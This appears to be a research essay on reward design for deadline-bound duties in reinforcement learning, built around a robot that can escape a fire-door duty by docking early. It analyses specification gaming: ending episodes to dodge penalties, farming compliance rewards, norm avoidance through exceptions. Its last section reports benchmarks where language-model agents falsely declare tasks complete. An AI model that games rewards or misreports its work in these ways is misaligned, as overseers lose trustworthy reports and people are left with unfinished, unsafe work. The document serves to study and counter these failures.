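A violation occurs if a duty is triggered and is still unfulfilled at its deadline. The deadline must fall within the episode, so a robot that ends the episode by docking at step 60, before the deadline, commits no violation.

Obligations can also be defined over runs that never end. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) does this with a deontic logic, a logic of what an agent ought to do. In its main example, a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital ought to avoid a children's playground with high probability. The hospital is an absorbing state, so the run continues there forever. If a designer modelled the dock the same way and kept the tracker running, the clock would reach step 70 with the door still open and the tracker would record a violation. Ordinary training software instead stops the tracker when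 the episode ends. The paper's method uses a model of the environment with known transition probabilities to check what an optimal policy does, and it can handle tens of thousands of states.

### Three places to put the reward

The designer could give the robot a penalty of 10 for violating the duty, a reward of 10 for fulfilling the duty, or a penalty of 0.2 for each step the duty is pending, up to the deadline. The table compares these options. Shutting the door still subtracts 5 from the robot's reward each time. The robot can shut the door 10 steps after opening it, and can reach the dock by step 40.

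| What the robot does | Penalty on violation | Reward on discharge | Charge while pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the door at step 30 | −5 | 5 | −7 |
| Ignores the door and keeps working | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Docks at step 60, door open | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Docks at step 40, door open | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Opens and shuts the door ten times | −50 | 50 | −70 |

If violations are penalized, the robot's best option is to leave before the deadline. If it misses the deadline, its incentive to leave depends on what the tracker does next. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler return the tracker to its starting state after a violation of this kind, so that it can detect later ones. If the duty is triggered by the act of opening the door, the robot receives one penalty of 10 and can then ignore the door. If it is triggered by the door being open, a new duty begins at once and the robot is penalized another 10 every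 50 steps. Its penalties would total 190 by step 1,000, so it would have a strong reason to end the episode soon after missing the first deadline.

A reward for discharging the duty makes shutting the door better than docking, but the robot can earn it repeatedly. Each time the robot opens and shuts the door, it gains a net 5. If that takes 10 steps, the robot gains more by repeating it than by doing any work that earns less than 0.5 per step. Lowering the reward to 5 or less removes the net gain from reopening the door, but also from shutting it the first time.

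A penalty for each step the duty is pending makes docking at step 60 worse than shutting the door, but docking at step 40 is still better. With this penalty, the robot should shut the door only if the dock is more than 35 steps from where it opened the door. Raising the penalty above 0.5 per step would make shutting the door better than docking at step 40, but it would not deter the robot from falling over at step 21, which ends the episode after one penalized step, unless the fall has its own penalty.

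*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, deals with a similar signal that repeats on every step. If the algorithm summed this signal, a longer path would look worse even if the agent had done nothing more to cause the problem. Alcaraz therefore has the algorithm pass back the worst single value along the path. With the fire door, this would remove the advantage of docking early, because the penalty would be the same after 1 step or 50, but it would also remove any advantage from shutting the door promptly.

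### Paying an agent for compliance

The designer might instead reward the agent for every step on which it complies. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) proposed giving an agent extra rewards for satisfying temporal-logic formulas. The software evaluates each formula on the episode so far, as if the episode had just ended.

When Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested this method on conditional rules, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of the reward and got stuck in cycles. A rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" is satisfied whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent earns the reward on almost every step.

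They illustrate the problem with a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for each item gathered and 100 for each item unloaded at the market. It also receives a reward r on every step that it doesn't break the rule against taking wood. It starts in an area with bandits, and has three main options:

1. It can fight its way out, gather only ore and reach the market, receiving r on 10 steps.
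2. It can also take the wood, which earns more points but loses r on one step.
3. It can stay and make 15 futile attempts to escape, receiving r on each, until it has taken so much damage that it loses 50 points.

At γ = 0.9, obeying the rule scores better than taking the wood only if r is above 103.1, and finishing the journey scores better than staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions. At γ = 0.8, any r between about 76 and 123 would meet both, but Neufeld and her co-authors point out that the designer may already have tuned γ for the main task.

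Their solution is to drop the reward for compliance and penalise violations, so an agent can no longer earn anything by prolonging the episode. But a duty with a deadline now has no effect on the score until the deadline arrives, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode before then.

A strict formula would behave differently under De Giacomo and colleagues' original method. Suppose the designer attaches a penalty to "the robot opened the door and never shut it afterwards". The software evaluates each step as if it were the last, so this formula is true on every step while the door is open. The robot therefore receives the penalty on each of those steps and can stop it by docking.

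### A robot that learns to shop

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) report the clearest experiment on ending an episode at a violation in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*. They describe a shop as an institution, meaning a set of norms and the roles, actions and objects that appear in them. Robby, a simulated robot, must pick up a pack of batteries, pay at the cash register and leave through the door, in that order. At each point in an episode, every norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral.

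In their first experiments, Robby received a reward of 1 only when it had fulfilled every norm, which also ended the episode. Otherwise the episode ended after 2,000 steps. Robby learned the task in a shop with 3 items and no requirement to leave through the door. With 13 items, it succeeded in only one of ten training runs. Almost all runs succeeded when the researchers cut Robby's observations from 162 numbers to 39 by leaving out most of the details about irrelevant items.

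Tomic and colleagues then added the requirement to leave through the door after paying, which made five norms in all, and gave Robby a reward of 0.2 for fulfilling each one. They compared two ways to treat a violation, either giving Robby no more rewards for norms but letting the episode continue, or restarting the episode at once. Over ten training runs of each kind, restarting gave slightly better results. They had expected restarting to help because it avoids updating the policy on uninformative steps and may save training time.

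The restart could have let Robby escape step penalties by breaking a norm. Each step had a penalty of 0.0001 to encourage Robby to finish quickly, so a full episode of 2,000 steps had a total penalty of 0.2. If Robby broke a norm at step 100 and the episode ended there, its total penalty would be only 0.01. Early in training, when Robby rarely earned any reward, breaking a norm quickly would have been the better choice. Tomic and colleagues prevented this by giving Robby, at the restart, all the step penalties it would have received by the end of the episode.

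With discounting, the charge is larger than it needs to be to remove the escape, so it also discourages violations. The experiment used γ = 0.99, at which the 1,900 remaining penalties are together worth only about 0.01, but Robby loses 0.19 at once. No version of the experiment restarted without the charge, so it doesn't show whether Robby would have used the escape.

The study also prevents Robby from earning the same reward repeatedly. Robby fulfils the norm of paying by paying at least once in the episode. The norm then stays fulfilled, so paying again earns no further reward. This works because each norm applies once per episode. It would not work for the fire door, where each opening creates a new duty.

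The requirement to pay has no deadline. If Robby wanders around the shop until step 2,000, it misses the rewards for paying and for completing the task, but incurs no penalty for the unpaid goods. Robby loses a lot by missing these rewards because shopping is its whole task. A delivery robot earns most of its reward from other work, so it would lose much less by neglecting a duty.

### Newer methods and what they count

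*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), a later paper by Neufeld and her colleagues, makes it easier to enforce many norms at once. Its method treats each norm as a separate objective, calculates its weight and guarantees that the agent minimises violations. But if a violation can occur only when the deadline arrives, a robot that always docks before then commits none, so it meets the guarantee even though it leaves the door open.

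Ranking norms strictly above the main task could make this worse. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler note that when some risk of violation is unavoidable, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its task and all lower-ranked norms to avoid a slight increase in that risk. If a robot with this ranking had a 1 per cent chance of missing the deadline while trying to shut the door, it would dock at once, however many deliveries remained. Their 2026 method lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight worsening on a higher-ranked one.

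An agent can also escape a duty without ending the episode. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent deliberately triggers an exception to a rule. In one example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if that ghost is next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

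The delivery robot could do something similar if the designer excused docked robots from shutting doors, which might seem reasonable since a docked robot can't move. Docking would then cancel the duty even if the episode continued, so extending the episode would not help.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often agents end episodes to escape pending duties. Researchers who already use a tracker could measure this by recording its state at the end of each episode. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does something similar for whole tasks, classifying runs as having reached the goal, reached a dead end or remained incomplete. For duties, researchers would report the shares discharged, violated and left pending. In 100 episodes with one door each, a robot that always shuts the door and a robot that always docks at step 60 both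 have zero violations, but the second leaves 100 duties pending.

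## Rules for settling unfinished duties at the end of an episode

In the fire-door example, the robot scores −5 by shutting the door and 0 by docking at step 60, because the duty disappears when the episode ends. A designer can settle the unfinished duty in at least five ways. The table gives each rule's undiscounted scores, counting only the door. Shutting the door in time always scores −5, so any exit that scores more than −5 is still worth using. In the last column, the robot opens a door at step 980 and reaches the time limit with 30 steps left to shut it.

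| Rule | Dock at step 60 | Fall at step 21 | Timeout, door opened at step 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count a pending duty as violated | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Bootstrap at the timeout | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Carry the duty into the next episode | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Disable docking while a duty is pending | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| Rank duties above reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No published experiment appears to compare these rules on the same task, so the case for and against each one is mostly arithmetic.

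### Charging for the open door at the exit

Under the first rule, the software checks the duty tracker when the episode ends and subtracts 10 if a duty is pending. Docking at step 60 then scores −10, so the robot scores higher if it shuts the door first. A fall or a timeout brings the same penalty, provided the designer applies the rule to every way an episode can end.

The penalty applies at step 60, even though the robot has 10 steps left, because a docked robot can't shut a door and would miss the deadline anyway.

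This penalty can be much smaller than one meant to stop the robot from leaving at all, since the robot is free to leave once it has shut the door. The penalty only has to exceed what the robot loses by shutting the door and taking the extra steps. In the crowded corridors, the robot loses 0.5 per step on average, so it loses 10 on a detour of 20 steps. It loses another 5 by shutting the door, for a total of 15, so with a penalty of only 10 it would leave the door open.

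*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), a study of agents that plan ahead, mentions three ways to treat norms that might be pending when a plan ends. The planner can count them all as violated, count them all as complied with, or assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends. The paper takes the third option, so no norms are left pending. A robot that can end its episode by docking at step 60 can break this assumption by docking before a deadline.

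A designer can also check the final state without a tracker. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) test household agents this way in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*. An agent that cooks a meal and leaves the stove on has finished its task but broken what they call a termination safety constraint. This check is simple, but it can't distinguish a door the agent opened from one a caretaker propped open.

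### When the penalty comes too late to matter

Discounting weakens a penalty applied at the end of an episode. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 due in 300 steps is discounted to 0.49, while shutting the door now reduces the return by 5. The discounted penalty exceeds 5 only if it is due in less than about 69 steps. The fire door's deadline of 50 steps is short enough, because a penalty at the deadline is discounted to 6.05 when the robot opens the door. Discounting becomes a problem when the deadline is distant, or when the duty is to shut the door at some point before the episode ends.

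If shutting the door always reduced the robot's reward by 5, the robot would put the job off until just before the end of the episode, when the penalty would count almost in full. But the reduction usually grows as the robot moves away from the door. If the robot is at the far end of the building when the episode is about to end, and going back would reduce its reward by 12, it does better to accept the penalty of 10.

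A designer could raise the penalty, but the right size depends on the delay. For a delay of 300 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 102. The same penalty would count for about 92 in an episode that ended after 10 steps, which would make the robot far too cautious on short trips.

Another option is to take the penalty in advance, as a deposit. The robot loses 10 when it opens the door and gets 10 back when it shuts the door. If the episode ends with the door open, the robot has already lost the 10, so the software doesn't have to check anything at the exit. Once the door is open, shutting it straight away earns 10 − 5 = 5, and waiting reduces that gain. The robot can't gain by opening and shutting the door repeatedly, because it loses at least 5 each time.

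The deposit increases the penalty for slow compliance, because the robot loses reward at once and the later refund is discounted. Opening the door and shutting it 50 steps later reduces the robot's discounted return by about 7, compared with about 3 under the ordinary rule. The robot therefore has more reason not to open the door.

### Duties that start just before the time limit

Suppose the robot opens a door at step 995 and would need 10 steps to shut it. If a technician switches the robot off at step 1,000 every evening, the door will stay open, so the penalty is appropriate. A robot that can observe the current step will learn not to open doors when too few steps remain to shut them.

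If the time limit exists only for training, the same penalty is a mistake. A robot that can't see the clock can't tell doors opened in the last 10 steps from any others, so it becomes slightly more reluctant to open any door. If it is equally likely to open a door at any step, the penalty averaged over all doors is 0.1 per door in a 1,000-step episode and 2 per door in a 50-step episode. Exempting doors opened in the last 10 steps would solve this, but a robot that could see the clock would then be able to open doors without penalty during those steps.

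Bootstrapping at the timeout works better for a training limit. The learning target then includes the estimated value of the state at the timeout, where the duty is still pending with, for example, 30 steps left. That value is about −5 if the robot usually shuts doors in time and about −10 if it usually ignores them. The estimate should be fairly reliable, since the robot will often have had 30 steps left on a duty earlier in an episode.

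The value function needs the tracker's state as an input. Without it, if only one similar scene in ten involves a duty, the estimate is −0.5 instead of −5. Bootstrapping at timeouts also doesn't apply when the episode ends by docking or falling, because those are terminations. A designer who doesn't trust the estimate could let the episode continue until the tracker settles the duty. That takes at most 50 extra steps if the robot can't open more doors in the meantime.

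### Starting the next episode with the door open

If the duty carries over, the next episode starts with the door still open and only the remaining steps to shut it. Suppose each episode starts at the dock, 20 steps from the door. A robot that docked at step 60 has 10 steps left, too few to reach the door, so it will incur the penalty early in the new episode. A robot that fell at step 21 has 49 steps left, enough to go back and shut the door.

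Carrying the duty into the next episode changes what the robot learns only if the learning algorithm connects the two episodes. If docking counts as a termination, the target for docking excludes everything that happens afterwards, so docking still scores 0. The algorithm then attributes the penalty to whatever the robot did in the next episode. The robot could also dock again immediately and score another 0. To remove the incentive, the target for docking has to include the value of the next starting state, with the duty still pending.

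The simulator must also reset the robot without resetting the door.

### Refusing to let the robot dock

A designer can disable docking while a duty is pending. At step 60 the robot can then shut the door for −5 or ignore it for −10, so it shuts the door. *SHIELDA* (2025), which classifies errors made by language-model agents, recommends a similar rule for an error it calls "stopping too early". The agent should check explicit completion criteria against the overall state of the task before it finishes. If it isn't clear whether the task is complete, it should postpone the ending, evaluate the task again or refer the matter to a supervisory controller.

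The scores for the other ways of ending the episode don't change. Falling over still scores 0, and so does opening a door late in the episode and waiting for the timeout. If the duty to close the door has no deadline, the robot can leave it open and keep working until time runs out.

Preventing an agent from ending an episode until it finishes its duties can also be dangerous. A robot that can't dock until it has shut a door may run out of battery in the corridor if the door jams, so it needs a way to be released from the requirement, such as calling a person. The restriction should apply only to the robot's own decision to stop, so that people can still switch it off.

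The robot also never learns the value of docking with a door open, because it can never try it. If the dock in the real building lacks the block, the robot may well dock with a door open.

### Putting duties first

The last rule in the table gives duties their own objective and ranks it above reward. The agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses among them based on reward. This doesn't solve the fire-door problem by itself. Docking before the deadline still counts as zero violations, so the robot chooses based on reward and docks.

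The ranking works when combined with the rule that counts a pending duty as violated. Docking with the door open then has one violation and shutting the door has none, so the robot shuts the door even if that lowers its reward by 500. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty size.

A separate objective can also avoid the discounting problem. Alcaraz uses no discount factor in the value function for violations, so a violation 300 steps away counts as much as one on the next step. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust an agent's policy to maximize its reward while keeping the undiscounted probability of some outcome within a limit. A designer could use the same approach to keep the share of episodes in which the robot leaves the fire door open below 1 per cent.

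A limit of this kind also tolerates a small risk, whereas a strict ranking does not.

### Ending the episode as a punishment

A designer might instead end the episode when the robot misses its deadline, so that it loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Like CaT's use of termination to penalize robots that exceed their physical limits, this works only if the robot's expected future reward is positive. If it would earn 0.2 on each of the 930 steps after the deadline, it would lose 186 by missing the deadline, far more than the 5 it would lose by shutting the door.

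Even when the threat works, the robot never practises correcting its violations. When Tomic and colleagues restarted the episode after a violation, their simulated shopper got more attempts at shopping correctly but could not practise going back to pay.

This matters more for an omission than for many accidents. A robot can't undo a collision, but it can still shut a fire door after the deadline, and smoke can get through while the door stays open. If training episodes always end when the robot misses the deadline, it never experiences what comes next, so its behaviour after that point depends on how its neural network happens to generalise. In a real building, a crowd might delay the robot past the deadline even if it had learned its duty well, and people would still need it to shut the door.

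Work on business regulation offers a better model. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines a "perdurant" obligation as one that stays in force after a missed deadline, though the violation typically brings a penalty. It also defines compensation as a set of further obligations that take effect after a violation. A robot that missed its deadline would still have to shut the door, and might also have to tell the caretaker how long it had been open.

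To teach this, the designer has to let the episode continue and make late compliance score higher than no compliance. The deposit can do both. Suppose the robot gets 10 back for shutting the door on time and 7 for shutting it late. After subtracting the 5 it loses by shutting the door, it gains 5 by being on time, 2 by being late, and nothing by docking with the door open. A penalty for each step of delay would also bring the robot back to the door, but it would give the robot a reason to end the episode first.

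### Avoiding the duty altogether

If the penalty for unfinished duties is large, a robot can also keep more reward by taking on fewer duties. Suppose each attempt to shut the door loses the robot 5 points of reward, and one attempt in five fails and also brings the penalty of 10. Opening the door then loses the robot 7 points on average, so it will take any detour that loses fewer.

The designer may want this avoidance, because a fire door is meant to hold back smoke and does so when the robot never opens it. Avoidance becomes excessive if the penalty is too large. At a penalty of 1,000, opening the door would reduce the robot's reward by an average of 205, and the robot would probably leave most parcels behind it undelivered.

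Avoidance is more harmful when a duty starts only once the agent discovers something. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated community, the cleaner has to act when it finds the river polluted. If the designer penalised unfinished duties, the cleaner could score better by staying away from the river, which would remain polluted. Starting the duty as soon as the river becomes polluted, whether or not the cleaner has seen it, would remove this incentive.

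An agent can also look for an exception, as in the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. When an exception makes a norm inapplicable, Alcaraz calls the norm defeated. The definition of norm avoidance allows two excuses for then doing what the norm forbids:

- something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal;
- the agent defeated the norm while following a compliant route to a goal, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

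Read literally, the definition requires both excuses at once. Alcaraz's own examples make sense only if one is enough.

In one of these examples, an autonomous tram may break the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds to make up the time. In another, an agent in a local energy network may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount of local energy. It deliberately uses slightly less, then buys cheap energy to store until prices rise. Alcaraz compares this behaviour to that of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside.

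To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent learn separate value functions for violations, for breaches of defeated norms, for goals and for reward. Three methods rank them in different ways:

- Lex minimises violations first, then breaches of norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two steps before reward. It maximises the number of goals reached, then minimises breaches of all norms, including those that something else defeated.
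- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses an agent that defeated a norm on the best compliant route to another goal.

Alcaraz tested these methods, along with an agent that only maximises reward, on six very small tasks with no randomness. The table shows which agents behaved correctly.

| Task | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car may use the pavement if the road is blocked; no other route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
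| Same, with a longer legal route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy agent uses less so that it may buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but using less also lets it share with neighbours | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tram waits so that it may speed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but waiting also serves a busy stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails on the second task because the car did not cause the blockage, so nothing in the ranking discourages it from driving on the pavement. The fourth task is a matter of judgement. Lex and Lex-C share energy with the neighbours but don't buy any afterwards, whereas Alcaraz thinks the agent may do both. Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C and regard all six of its results as correct.

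These results show that the rankings can express Alcaraz's idea of correct behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on a robot. The six tasks are based on the same considerations as the definition, such as who defeated the norm and whether a compliant route existed. For tasks that involve chance, Alcaraz suggests tolerating actions slightly below the best at each stage of the ranking. The methods don't cover agents that defeat norms for one another.

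If the designer excuses docked robots from shutting doors, a robot can open a door and then defeat its duty to shut it by docking. Lex would rank this below shutting the door before docking, however much reward docking saved, provided the software still records the door as open when the robot docks.

Lex has no objection to a robot that never opens the door, because that robot complies with the norm. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents, unlike people, have no right to use loopholes and should behave ideally, not just permissibly. Even by that standard, leaving the door shut can be the right choice. Waiting for a person to open it and following them through is harder to defend, because the robot avoids the duty but the door may still stay open.

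### Agents that declare themselves finished

Many language-model agents decide for themselves when a task is over, and several tests from 2026 show that they often stop with work left undone. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of patient-advocacy agents, the agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the case was complete, but 233 of these summaries (32 per cent) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. The agents did no work at all in only 3 per cent of the early finishes. They usually started the task but mostly failed to find the way to complete it.

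*Bank-World* (2026) shows the same problem in banking tasks. Four models made an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but left required actions incomplete in 173 of those. Nearly half of these failures came from three tasks, which suggests they were due more to trouble with particular steps than to a general tendency to quit.

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a simulated two-armed robot. A model could end an attempt by calling `done` and stating whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and wrongly reported success in 3 of those 20. Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one set of supporting software and in 11 of 41 with another. Claude Sonnet 5 reached a limit on time or tool calls before declaring an outcome in 69 of its 75 attempts.

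In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated homes, where the agent had to end each episode by reporting the result. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0 per cent of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9 per cent. In each of the ten models they studied most closely, between 65 and 88 per cent of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues say that these agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and that their test can't distinguish the two.

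They then told the agents whenever an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4 worked longer, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But its rate of running out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of both completing a task and reporting it correctly rose by only 0.9 points. Making an agent less likely to stop early therefore doesn't ensure that it finishes the task.

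These four tests mostly concern ordinary tasks, but two from 2025 include safety duties. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places agents in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. About three quarters of the risks require the agent to do something after a risky action, such as turning off the stove after using it. Any duty left unfulfilled when the agent's plan ends counts as a failure. Given a general reminder about safety, six open-source models fulfilled between 18.8 and 81.8 per cent of the follow-up duties they had triggered.

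When Lu and colleagues asked one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to identify the risks before planning, this share rose from 53.2 to 73.3 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 66.5 to 49.1 per cent. The measure counts only the duties an agent triggers, so an agent that never turns on the stove can't be marked down for leaving it on. Also reporting the number of duties triggered would show whether the model had met its duties more reliably or had avoided some of the risky actions.

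Huang and colleagues found that their agents left dangerous conditions at the end of a task much more often than they took actions that were dangerous in themselves. They compared total violations, so part of the difference may come from how many chances the tasks offered for each kind of violation. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe plans reduced the share of completed tasks that were unsafe to 1.5 per cent for a model based on Llama-3-8B, compared with 7.9 per cent for an earlier training method.

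Neither study shows that an agent ended a task to escape a safety duty. An agent that leaves the stove on may have forgotten it or failed to recognise the danger. Researchers could test for escape by varying how much work it takes to turn the stove off. If agents were reminded that the stove was on and still stopped early more often when turning it off took ten steps than when it took one, forgetting would be a less likely explanation.
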